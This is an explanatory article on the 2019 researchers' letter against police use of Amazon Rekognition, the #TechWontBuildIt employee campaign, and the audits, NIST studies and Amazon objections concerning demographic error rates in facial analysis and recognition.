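# The 2019 AI researchers' letter on Amazon Rekognition and #TechWontBuildIt

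## The letter, its signatories and the protests against police use of Rekognition

On 3 April 2019 a group of artificial-intelligence researchers published an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition, its cloud service for analysing images and video, to the police. They wrote it to defend an audit of Rekognition that Inioluwa Deborah Raji, of the University of Toronto, and Joy Buolamwini, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had published that January. Raji and Buolamwini tested the service as outsiders, seeing only its inputs and outputs, and found that it got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Two executives at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division that sells Rekognition, had attacked the audit in blog posts. They were Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence, and Michael Punke, vice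 president of global public policy.

The researchers answered both men by name. Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner* quotes them calling the executives' response "disappointing". Punke had written that AWS supported legislation to protect civil liberties. The researchers replied that no such legislation was in place, so Amazon should stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement. Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition* describes this as a request to stop until laws and oversight exist, which seems the natural reading.

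The letter was published on 3 April 2019. Quartz gave that date, as did two pieces written the same day, O'Brien's Associated Press report *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (2019) and ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts* (2019). Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* dates the letter to "late last month", but that article is evidently later, since it counted about 45 names where the same-day reports counted 25 or 26.

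### What Rekognition does, and for which police forces

Rekognition dates from 2016. According to AWS's *Some quick thoughts on the public discussion regarding facial recognition*, it was meant to make deep learning inexpensive and easy for developers to use. A developer sends an image through an API, the interface that connects outside software to the service, and gets back an answer with a confidence score, a numerical estimate of how reliable the answer is.

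Rekognition does two jobs with faces, which Wood described in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, his reply to the audit. Facial analysis finds a face in a picture and assigns it attributes such as gender, glasses or a smile. A picture library might use it to find every photograph of somebody in sunglasses. Face recognition compares faces to judge whether they belong to the same person. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a Washington think tank that took Amazon's side on this point, divides face recognition into one-to-one matching, which confirms whether two images match, and one-to-many matching, which searches a database for similar faces. A sheriff's deputy who runs a still from a shop camera against a file of arrest photographs is using one-to-many matching.

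Raji and Buolamwini tested facial analysis, while the letter's signatories were worried about police use of face recognition. Amazon based much of its reply on this difference.

The public knew of two police customers, mainly through the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that spent six months obtaining emails between Amazon and local governments. The documents behind the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology* indicate that the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon and the city of Orlando, Florida, both became customers in 2017. Washington County loaded at least 300,000 mugshots into a database and built a mobile app that let deputies check a picture against it. Privacy International's *Amazon provides low-cost automated facial recognition to US police* puts the cost at between $6 and $12 a month.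 Orlando's project was more ambitious. By Amazon's account, the system was searching live footage from cameras around the city for "people of interest". Amazon also promised the city free consulting.

The ACLU asked both governments for records of any public discussion before they acquired the service, and for rules on its use. Neither identified any. The ACLU could not establish how many other agencies had bought Rekognition, and Amazon would not say how police or intelligence agencies were using it.

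By April 2019 the Washington County file had grown to roughly 350,000 photographs. Chris Adzima, an information systems analyst for the sheriff, told O'Brien that any bias in the software did not affect police action, because a human made the final decision. The letter's signatories doubted that this safeguard would work. VentureBeat quotes their warning about "automation bias", in which people think an automated answer is more correct than it is and cut short their own scrutiny. Judging between the two views would require figures on how often deputies overruled the software, which Adzima did not offer.

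### The ACLU's test on Congress

After its disclosures, the ACLU tested Rekognition's face recognition, as described in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018). For $12.33, the organisation built a searchable database from 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it with official pictures of every sitting member of the House and Senate. Rekognition matched 28 of the legislators to photographs of other people.

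Nearly 40% of the 28 false matches, or about 11, were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Congress has 535 seats, so Rekognition falsely matched roughly one in ten members of colour and one in 25 of the rest.

The ACLU's test shows that anyone using the service with its default settings would quickly get false matches. The evidence for a racial gap is weaker because it rests on 11 people and Snow does not give the racial make-up of the arrest photographs. If the database contained many Black faces, a Black legislator would be more likely to resemble someone in it by chance. Suppe (2018) reported in *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test* that the ACLU left the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards an answer, at the default of 80%. Amazon objected that it recommended 99% for police work, and it later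 made a similar complaint about the audit.

### From the disclosures to the letter

Eight months separate the ACLU's disclosures from the audit. The exchange that followed took about ten weeks.

- **22 May 2018.** The ACLU releases the emails. On the same day it and some three dozen other organisations write to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in a letter that Human Rights Watch also signed, demanding that the company "take Rekognition off the table for governments".
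- **26 July 2018.** The ACLU publishes its test on Congress.
- **24 January 2019.** *The New York Times* reports the audit, which Raji and Buolamwini publish that month at a conference on AI, ethics and society.
- **By 27 January 2019.** Wood's post is out. ITIF was already quoting it on that date.
- **7 February 2019.** Punke publishes AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*, which dismisses outside tests of Rekognition as improper use of the service and proposes guidelines for lawmakers.
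- **3 April 2019.** The researchers publish their letter.

Amazon at first declined to comment on the letter. A spokeswoman then told Metz and Singer that the company had updated Rekognition since the audit and had found no differences in error rates by gender or race in its own similar tests (*A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology*, 2019).

### Who signed

The best-known signatory was Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who a week earlier had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks that underlie modern face recognition. Anima Anandkumar's signature was probably the most awkward for Amazon, because she had been a principal scientist at AWS. She had since become a professor at the California Institute of Technology and director of research at the chip maker Nvidia. Speaking for herself and not for Nvidia, she told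 Quartz that the letter's technical nature had persuaded her to sign. She wanted the scientific argument about how to measure these systems to come before legislation, and regulation that would not stop research.

The *Times* report, which Low (2019) reproduced in *Why AI Experts From Google, Facebook, Microsoft Urge Amazon To Stop Selling*, has the fullest press list of signatories. It includes Margaret Mitchell, Andrea Frome and Timnit Gebru of Google, Georgia Gkioxari of Facebook, and William Isaac of DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Others came from Microsoft, Intel and several universities. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, a doctoral candidate in Colorado who studied how software like Rekognition encodes gender, told Quartz that customers can use a cloud service maliciously without its supplier knowing.

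Unlike the other signatories, Gebru was partly defending her own work. She had co-written *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and Raji and Buolamwini built the new audit on it. Her involvement is no reason to discount her arguments, but the letter's value as an independent judgement comes from the other signatories.

Bloomberg and Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* both counted 26 signatories on the day the letter came out. The list then grew to about 45, according to Computerworld. It seems to have kept growing, since in 2021 Johnson's *Black women, AI, and overcoming historical patterns of abuse* reported more than 70 signatories.

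### #TechWontBuildIt

The researchers joined a campaign that was almost a year old and had come partly from inside Amazon. In the summer of 2018 the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group without a central organiser, held meetings in San Francisco and Seattle on the theme #TechWontBuildIt. More than 100 people came to the San Francisco meeting, many of them too worried about their jobs to give reporters their names. KQED's *In a Direct Challenge to Their Employers, Tech Workers Begin to Organize* explains the slogan by engineers' leverage, because a company cannot supply a tool to people who would abuse it if its engineers refuse to build it. Several speakers brought up IBM, whose machines had helped Nazi Germany classify its victims.

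Tarnoff plausibly argues in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* that a few hundred software engineers can put pressure on even a very large company because they are expensive to hire and train and can usually find another job. Visible discontent threatens the firm's ability to keep them, even without a strike. Google's staff showed that this could work in early June 2018, when the company responded to months of internal protest by announcing that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with machine learning. Within a month, employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce had written their own protest letters, and by Tarnoff's account #TechWontBuildIt became the collective name for these campaigns.

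The Amazon letter, which Gizmodo obtained and printed, was addressed to Bezos and made three demands:

1. Stop selling face recognition to law enforcement.
2. Stop providing infrastructure to Palantir, a data-mining firm whose software served Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and to any other partner that enabled ICE.
3. Adopt strong transparency and accountability measures, including a list of the police agencies that use Amazon's services and an account of how they use them.

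The ACLU's disclosures had prompted the first demand. The second was a response to the separation of migrant children from their parents at the US border that spring. Gizmodo thought this demand was new because employees had used earlier letters to ask a company to cancel one of its own contracts, whereas Amazon's employees were asking it to remove a customer from its cloud. They summed up the principle behind all three demands by calling for "a choice in what we build, and a say in how it is used".

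Just over 100 people had signed at first, according to Privacy SOS's *Amazon workers demand the company stop selling face surveillance tech to police*. The number had reached 450 by October 2018, according to Carbone (2018) in *450 Amazon employees protest facial recognition software being sold to police*, and more than 500 by July 2019. The later figures come from the campaigners or their supporters, and even 500 people were a small fraction of Amazon's workforce. When organisers recirculated the petition in 2019 through an internal mailing list called We Won't Build It, some colleagues replied that they had no objection to police sales, and others that they supported ICE's mission, as BuzzFeed News reported in *Amazon Said The Government Should Decide Whether It Can Sell Tech*. At that point Amazon had given no sign of reconsidering its business with Palantir or the police, and it did not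 suspend police use of Rekognition's face comparison until June 2020.

Gray (2018) reported in *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement* that nineteen Amazon shareholders wrote to Bezos in the same week as the employees, worried among other things that foreign governments would use Rekognition to find and detain democracy advocates. Academics also sent a letter, ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Amazon Employees*, to Bezos, Wood and a third Amazon executive. Snow put the number of academics above 400 by late July. Their letter repeats the demands about police sales and Palantir and adds a call for guidelines against turning such technology into weapons. It also cites Orlando as a city that had dropped Rekognition over privacy concerns. That claim was at best premature, because a records request in MuckRock's *Orlando facial recognition* refers to a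 memo of 6 July 2018 in which city officials asked to continue the pilot.

Bengio signed both the academics' letter of 2018 and the letter of April 2019, which each ask Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police. The academics argued in 2018 that a highly accurate system would be a grave threat to society, and that even the best traditional regulation would almost certainly fail to contain it. On that view, improving Rekognition would not remove the danger and might increase it. The objections in the 2019 letter are based on evidence of error and the absence of law, so a company could in principle meet them by fixing the errors and waiting for the law. Bengio's comments to Bloomberg fit the 2019 position, since he hoped for government rules that would keep well-behaved companies from losing out to less scrupulous rivals.

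Unlike either group of researchers, Amazon's employees could withhold their work. The signatories whom the press named in April 2019 all worked elsewhere, several of them for companies that made or used face recognition, and Anandkumar had already left Amazon. As experts, they could put pressure on the company by telling legislators, reporters and its customers that two executives had misdescribed the science. Bloomberg, Quartz, VentureBeat and the Associated Press covered the letter without mentioning #TechWontBuildIt. Its demand about the police connects it to that movement more than its method does.

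## How the two audits measured error and what they found

Accounts of the dispute often confuse two audits. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested Microsoft, IBM and Face++, but not Amazon, in April and May 2017. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on those three companies on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition firm. Researchers also confuse them. For example, *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) lists Amazon among the services with error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, a figure that Buolamwini and Gebru measured for IBM's system.

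Both audits tested gender classification, the facial analysis task of labelling a face male or female. They used the same photographs, so any weakness in the test set affects both.

### The test set

Existing test sets included too few darker-skinned women to reveal whether a system performed poorly on them. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the people in IJB-A, a set that the US government had released as geographically diverse, and found that 4.4% were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. A system could mislabel all of those darker-skinned women and still be right about 95% of the people in the set.

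They therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) from portraits of 1,270 members of six national parliaments. Parliamentarians are public figures with known identities, and governments post their portraits online under permissive licences. The countries had to provide a balance of women and men and a wide range of skin tones. Rwanda had the world's highest proportion of women in parliament, and Senegal and South Africa had the next highest in Africa. Iceland, Finland and Sweden also ranked high and have mostly lighter-skinned populations. Most of the portraits are from South Africa (437) and Sweden (349), while only 63 are from Iceland.

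Buolamwini and Gebru sorted people by skin type instead of race because skin tone varies widely within a racial category, and racial categories differ between countries and change over time. A test set of lighter-skinned Black people would appear racially diverse without testing how well a system works on dark skin. Skin type also directly affects how people appear in photographs, since default camera settings favour lighter skin.

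The audits used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Three annotators, including the authors, labelled the faces, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin types. The audits call types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker. Using two broad groups reduces the effect of small mistakes, since a type judged from a photograph can easily be off by one. However, the scale is uneven, because three of its six types can describe people seen as White.

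The annotators judged gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance, so the labels record whether other people perceive someone as a woman or a man. The labels have only these two categories because the companies' services used only these two. Combining gender with skin type gives four groups: about 271 darker women, 318 darker men, 296 lighter women and 385 lighter men.

### The error rate and the results of 2017

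The error rate of a group is a simple fraction:

error rate = faces in the group with the wrong label ÷ faces in the group that the service processed

The error rates in the *Gender Shades* table are the share of each group's faces that were misclassified, since their average, weighted by group size, equals the overall rate. The table instead describes them as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of "female" answers that were wrong.

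In the 2018 audit, Raji and Buolamwini left out any face that a service failed to detect, and they accepted whichever label it returned, whatever the confidence score. Leaving out undetected faces favours the companies, because failing to detect a dark face does not count as an error. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, Buolamwini's own struggles with face detection systems inspired the master's thesis from which the project grew.

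The 2017 error rates were:

| Company | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three systems did worst on darker women, by a wide margin. The Face++ results show why the audit had to combine gender with skin type. Compared with its results for lighter men, Face++ did slightly better on darker men and about five percentage points worse on lighter women. If gender and skin type affected errors separately, Face++ would be expected to mislabel about 6% of darker women, but it mislabelled more than a third.

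Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality could explain the gap, since portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper and those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits had consistent pose and lighting and a resolution comparable to Europe's, and where parliament had both lighter members (91) and darker ones (346). The gap remained, with Microsoft mislabelling 23.8% of the darker women, IBM 33.1% and Face++ 36.0%, while none of the three mislabelled any lighter women.

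The South African subset had only about 27 lighter women, too few to show that their true error rate is zero. But a system that failed on a quarter of such women would almost certainly have made at least one mistake, so image quality is unlikely to be the main explanation. The check cannot separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of hair, makeup or face shape, which may also differ between groups within one country.

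Buolamwini and Gebru sent each company the paper, with the company names removed, on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before *The New York Times* reported the results. Computer security researchers follow a similar procedure when they tell a firm about a flaw before telling the public. All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

### The retest of August 2018

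Raji and Buolamwini wanted to know whether public naming had changed the companies' products. They added Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit, and Amazon because of its police customers. Their results, beside those of 2017, were:

| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
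| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.60% | not tested | 22.50% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.66% | not tested | 31.37% |

Amazon had the highest error rate of the five companies, both overall and for darker-skinned women, but it made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

Amazon's Rekognition mislabelled 85 of about 271 darker women (31.37%) and 110 of all 1,270 people in the test (8.66%). Both percentages correspond to whole numbers of faces in the full set, so Rekognition probably detected nearly every face. Darker women were about a fifth of the people tested but accounted for 77% of the errors. The other 25 errors were among the roughly 614 darker men and lighter women. Chance cannot explain the gap, since the margin of error on Amazon's rate for darker women is about ±5.5 percentage points.

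Rekognition was right more than 91% of the time overall, but that average depends heavily on who is in the photographs. With the mix of people in IJB-A, the same error rates for each group would have produced an overall accuracy of roughly 97%, because darker women would have made up 4.4% of the set instead of 21.3%.

Raji and Buolamwini concluded that public naming had pushed the first three companies to improve. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos only weakly supports this conclusion. Nobody had tested those two companies in 2017, so they might also have been improving, but from higher error rates.

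The three companies may also have tuned their systems to this particular test. Raji and Buolamwini say that nobody had shared the PPB with any company, but the 2018 paper described it well enough for others to rebuild it. A team at IBM Research did so for its own study, *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018), collecting 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and labelling them by hand. The August 2018 version of IBM's service mislabelled 17.5% of the darker women in this set, close to the 17.0% in the audit. In any case, overfitting can't explain Rekognition's errors, since tuning to the PPB could only have improved its results on that test.

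The test has other limits. The portraits are well lit and show cooperative adults facing the camera, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on more difficult pictures. The binary labels also exclude some people. *Fairness through Feedback* reports a 2019 study by Scheuerman, who signed the letter, and colleagues. The study found that commercial services, including Amazon's, did consistently worse on transgender people and had no label for non-binary people.

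### Whether skin colour causes the errors

An audit of this kind measures whom the errors affect, not why they occur. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that darker skin might correlate with facial geometry, or with ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the companies' training data. In her thesis, Buolamwini had asked for research on features other than skin type, and Muthukumar and colleagues took up the request.

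They digitally lightened the skin of the darker women in their copy of the PPB and ran IBM's service again. The lightening alone corrected the labels of only five or nine of the 212 women, depending on the method. Darkening the skin of the 296 lighter women caused the service to mislabel at most two whom it had labelled correctly before. Skin colour by itself evidently had little to do with the errors.

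Hair length seemed a more likely cause, but it did not explain the whole gap. IBM's service was right about 92% of the darker women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair, and short hair was much more common among the darker women (72%) than the lighter ones (46%). But the service was right about 90% of the lighter women with short hair, 15 points more than for darker women with short hair. The team then trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude hair, which still did far worse on darker women. Further analysis pointed to lips, eyes, cheeks and makeup as possible causes.

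Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, went further by using an image generator to produce 1,000 sets of eight matched synthetic faces. All four authors were affiliated with Amazon Web Services, so their employer had a stake in the results, though the method deserves consideration on its merits. Within each set, the faces differed in skin tone, hair length and gender, and the generator kept everything else as constant as it could. Synthetic faces have no true gender, so human annotators judged which gender each one appeared to be. After discarding unconvincing or ambiguous faces and those of children and teenagers, the team had 5,335 images.

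They also trained two gender classifiers. On a replica of the PPB, both did much worse on darker women, as the commercial systems had. On the matched synthetic faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, but facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all mattered. Balakrishnan and colleagues think the PPB gives misleading results because almost none of its lighter women have short hair. If a classifier tends to label people with short hair as men, the women it mislabels will then be mostly darker, and the errors will appear to be caused by dark skin.

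This result may not apply to Rekognition, because the team did not test any commercial system. They also acknowledge that their generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. A classifier could use the earrings as a clue, which would make darker women artificially easy to label and could hide a real effect of skin colour. The two groups of researchers also disagree about hair, which Muthukumar and colleagues ruled out as the cause.

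They agree that skin tone alone is probably not the main cause. This weakens the simplest explanation of the audits' results, that the software performs poorly on dark skin, and it affects the remedy. Balakrishnan and colleagues would add short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues want more variety in ethnicity, profession and culture. But recolouring a face does not change its shape, so neither experiment rules out bias against women of African descent. The cause also does not change the finding that Rekognition labelled 85 women as men.

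Racial gaps can persist even when the test uses matched synthetic faces. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, used a similar method to test three research face recognition systems and found lower accuracy for Black and East Asian faces.

### Later tests of Rekognition

The Algorithmic Justice League no longer distributes the PPB, citing European data protection law, so later researchers have used other faces. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai in October 2019. The team included three of the auditors, and no earlier audit had covered Clarifai. They tested five tasks using photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups.

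Amazon now labelled gender correctly 99.75% of the time, with a gap of half a percentage point between its best and worst groups. This fits its April 2019 statement that it had updated Rekognition. Clarifai's gap was still 19.1 points, between lighter men and darker women. Amazon did worse at estimating age, which the earlier audits had not covered. It was right only 58.4% of the time, even with an eight-year margin, and its accuracy was 29.1 points lower for darker women than for lighter men. Its largest gap in naming celebrities was 6.7 points.

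Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks on which somebody has publicly embarrassed them. The results are consistent with this, but without an earlier measurement of Rekognition's age estimates, nobody can tell whether they had improved too. The near-perfect gender score also calls for caution, because the photographs came from a public collection that any company could have used for training, and they showed some of the most photographed people in the world.

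Rekognition made more errors on less famous faces. It scored 99.5% on the celebrity photographs from *Saving Face*. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 6,579 portraits of cricketers from eight countries. Rekognition mislabelled 4.6% of the women from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, and 17.9% of the women from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies. The rate for men was about 1% in both groups of countries. Because 86% of the players were men, the overall error was only about 2.4%, which again obscured the high error rate for the worst-served group.

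Jaiswal and colleagues grouped players by country and did not label their skin type, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 2018 figure of 31.37%. They are still good evidence that Amazon had not solved the problem for women in general. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) found that Rekognition's score on gender fell from 100% for women rated attractive to 88.96% for women rated unattractive, and that the drop was larger for Asian women.

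None of these tests covers face matching, the function that police use. In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) compared how accurately five cloud services judge whether two photographs show the same person. Rekognition was one of the more accurate, but in the test with celebrity photographs its error rates were markedly higher for Asian women. The pattern changed when the researchers used photographs of Olympic athletes instead, and they advise assuming that much of the apparent bias came from the choice of photographs.

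## Amazon's objections to the audit and the replies

Wood objected mainly that the audit measured facial analysis, whereas police use face recognition. In his reply for AWS, he also complained that the auditors had ignored confidence scores and tested an old version of Rekognition, that Amazon's own tests contradicted their results, and that Amazon could not reproduce them. Punke added that outside testers had refused to release their data.

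### Facial analysis and face recognition

Wood was right that a test of gender classification does not measure how often Rekognition matches the wrong people. Gender classification has two possible answers, while a search for a suspect can return anyone in the database. Nobody can calculate a rate of false matches from the 31.37% error rate for darker-skinned women. The auditors had partly invited the objection, since Wood could quote their stated aim of exposing "performance vulnerabilities in commercial facial recognition products".

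But Wood went further and called the two functions "completely different" in their underlying technology and training data. ITIF quoted him with approval and compared the difference to the one between apple trees and apple sauce. According to Biometric Update, the letter's signatories argued that the technologies are related, directly or indirectly depending on the approach, and that machine learning researchers consider recognition a particular type of facial analysis. VentureBeat reports that they also said developers can use face recognition datasets to train facial analysis models. They concluded that bias in one system "is cause for concern in the other".

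Amazon's descriptions suggest that "completely different" was an overstatement. According to AWS's service card, Rekognition matches faces by finding the face in each image, cropping and aligning it, converting it to a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Facial analysis also has to find the face first. However, problems with finding faces cannot explain the audit's results, because the auditors left out every face that a service failed to detect. Only Amazon knew whether the later stages of the two processes shared training data or components, and Wood gave no details.

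ITIF also argued that the audit had no bearing on policing, because police do not use software to determine the gender of people they meet. Buolamwini replied that police could use gender to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. A few months later, in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she told Congress that The Intercept had reported that IBM gave New York police tools to search video for people by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair. Police were plainly interested in facial analysis, but neither example shows that any force used Rekognition's gender labels. Amazon's later documentation, AWS's *public class Gender*, advises against such use and recommends the labels for aggregate statistics that do not identify specific users.

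### What NIST found about matching

In December 2019, eight months after the letter, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published better evidence on bias in matching. It had tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from government databases. NIST counted false positives, in which an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, in which it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

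A NIST study found that in one-to-one matching, algorithms often had false positive rates 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. NIST also tested one-to-many matching, the kind police use, on 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found more false positives for Black women. Some algorithms avoided this gap, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate. Algorithms from Asian developers showed no dramatic gap between Asian and white faces in one-to-one matching. Patrick Grother, the study's lead author, thought this was an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help, although the study did not investigate causes.

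Amazon did not submit an algorithm to NIST. It said that NIST's test could not easily examine a cloud service, according to ID Tech Wire. Wood had written in January that nobody could download Rekognition to test it outside AWS, and that testing its components in isolation would not replicate how customers used it. The objection has some merit, because NIST studied algorithms detached from the cloud and from proprietary training data, according to Carrier Management (2019). But Microsoft, which also sold facial analysis through the cloud, did take part.

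Buolamwini called the NIST study "a comprehensive rebuttal" of people who said that AI bias was no longer an issue. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) drew nearly the opposite conclusion, stressing that the best algorithms had "vanishingly small differences" in error rates between groups. Both sides had some support because the algorithms varied. NIST found demographic differences in most of the algorithms it tested, so the signatories had good reason to worry about bias in matching. But the study could not establish whether Rekognition had the problem, or whether a company's errors in gender classification predict its errors in matching.

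NIST's more recent results are similar. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, reports that the leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still make errors more often for some groups than others. False positives are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with exceptions. NIST estimates that one algorithm falsely matches West African women about 60 times as often as European women, and another about four times as often.

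Even a very low error rate matters when the database is large. An algorithm that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000 would return about 35 false matches if it compared a suspect with 350,000 photographs, roughly the number in Washington County's database in 2019.

NIST agrees with Amazon that the press confuses facial analysis with facial recognition, and it evaluates the two in separate programmes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also gives some support to the signatories' argument about shared data. It says that gaps in false positives can arise when the training images include too few people from a group, and a similar shortage could plausibly cause errors in gender classification. If a company trained both functions on the same unbalanced collection, both might fail for the same people. Wood said that Amazon trained the two on different data, which would weaken the link, but outsiders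 could not check this.

### The confidence threshold

Wood argued that nobody could judge the results without knowing which confidence scores the auditors had accepted. The auditors had accepted all of them, which ITIF thought exaggerated the problem because low-confidence errors counted as much as high-confidence ones.

Discarding uncertain answers lowers the measured error rate whenever wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones. Suppose a service labels 200 women and gets 34 of them wrong, an error rate of 17%. A strict threshold might remove 30 of the wrong answers and 50 of the right ones, leaving four errors among 120 answers, or 3.3%. The service is no better at recognising women, and 80 of the 200 now get no label.

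IBM's results show how much a confidence threshold can change the error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the first audit, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. They found that IBM had counted only answers with at least 99% confidence. The threshold probably accounts for most of the difference, because IBM researchers later found an error rate of 17.5% on another replica of the test set. The 3.46% figure does not show how many women IBM's service left unlabelled, or whether it left more darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men without a label. ITIF cited the 3.46% and 16.97% figures against the auditors but wrongly attributed the higher one to the first audit, when it came from the August 2018 retest.

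Buolamwini replied that a system can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and that, according to NIST research, people who use facial analysis often keep the default settings. An audit without a confidence threshold therefore reasonably tests what a careless developer would get, though it may overstate the errors a careful one would see. A fair audit could report results with and without a threshold, and give the share of unlabelled faces beside each error rate. Amazon was in a good position to publish this comparison for Rekognition but did not.

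Wood and Punke linked the 99% figure to police use of face recognition, which the audit had not tested. But Amazon documentation quoted by ITIF also recommended 99% for facial analysis wherever a wrong classification could harm the people in the images. Amazon's advice to police had varied. Gizmodo quotes a company statement, made in response to the ACLU's test on Congress, that told police to use at least 95%. Wood's post about that test recommended 99%, as excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018).

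The Washington County Sheriff's Office, which Amazon had held up as an example, was not following this advice. A spokesperson for the office told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." The office later explained that it treated search results as leads, not matches, and that its policy barred investigators from acting on a lead alone. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog in Washington, D.C., the system returned the five most similar faces however low their scores, and Amazon had helped design how the office used it. Business Insider cites a *Washington Post* finding that deputies did not see the scores.

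Police systems have historically searched this way, according to NIST, returning a fixed number of candidates with no threshold. The right person will usually be among them if the suspect is in the database, but otherwise every candidate is a false positive that a human has to rule out. A threshold would remove many of these false leads, but it would also remove some correct ones. One of the sheriff's slides showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have discarded.

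Amazon told Gizmodo that it was not irresponsible for police to use Rekognition without the 99% threshold, and it declined to say whether it tracked the thresholds its customers chose. This response undermines Amazon's objection more than anything the auditors wrote. Amazon could reasonably say that the 99% threshold gave better results, but that could not reassure the public about police searches that used no threshold.

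A similarity score of 99% does not mean that a match has a 99% chance of being right. NIST warns that such scores are not probabilities, and AWS now tells customers that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match. The same threshold can also produce very different error rates for different groups. NIST tested an algorithm from Innovatrics at a fixed threshold and found that it falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches for both groups without necessarily closing the gap between them. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives.

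### The age of the tested version

Amazon released an update on 21 November 2018, three months after the auditors' test, and the audit came out two months after that. So Wood and ITIF were right that the results did not describe the version on sale in January 2019.

Amazon promised that the update would improve gender classification but did not say by how much. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018) gives figures only for other functions. Rekognition could now find 40% more of the faces it had previously missed in difficult images, and its searches returned 30% more correct best matches. The near-perfect gender scores in *Saving Face*, from October 2019, suggest that gender classification did improve, at least on photographs of celebrities.

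Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using older versions, and she asked how many had adopted the new one. Her point is stronger for face recognition than for the gender classification she had tested. According to an answer in *AWS Rekognition Algorithm Changes*, on Amazon's support forum AWS re:Post, a collection of faces stays on the model version with which the customer created it. Moving to a newer model is optional and requires indexing all the faces again in a new collection. If the same rule applied in 2019, a sheriff's office that had loaded its mugshots in 2017 would have kept searching them with the 2017 model until it indexed them again in a new collection. The answer does not mention gender labels, for which AWS said customers could use the improvements immediately.

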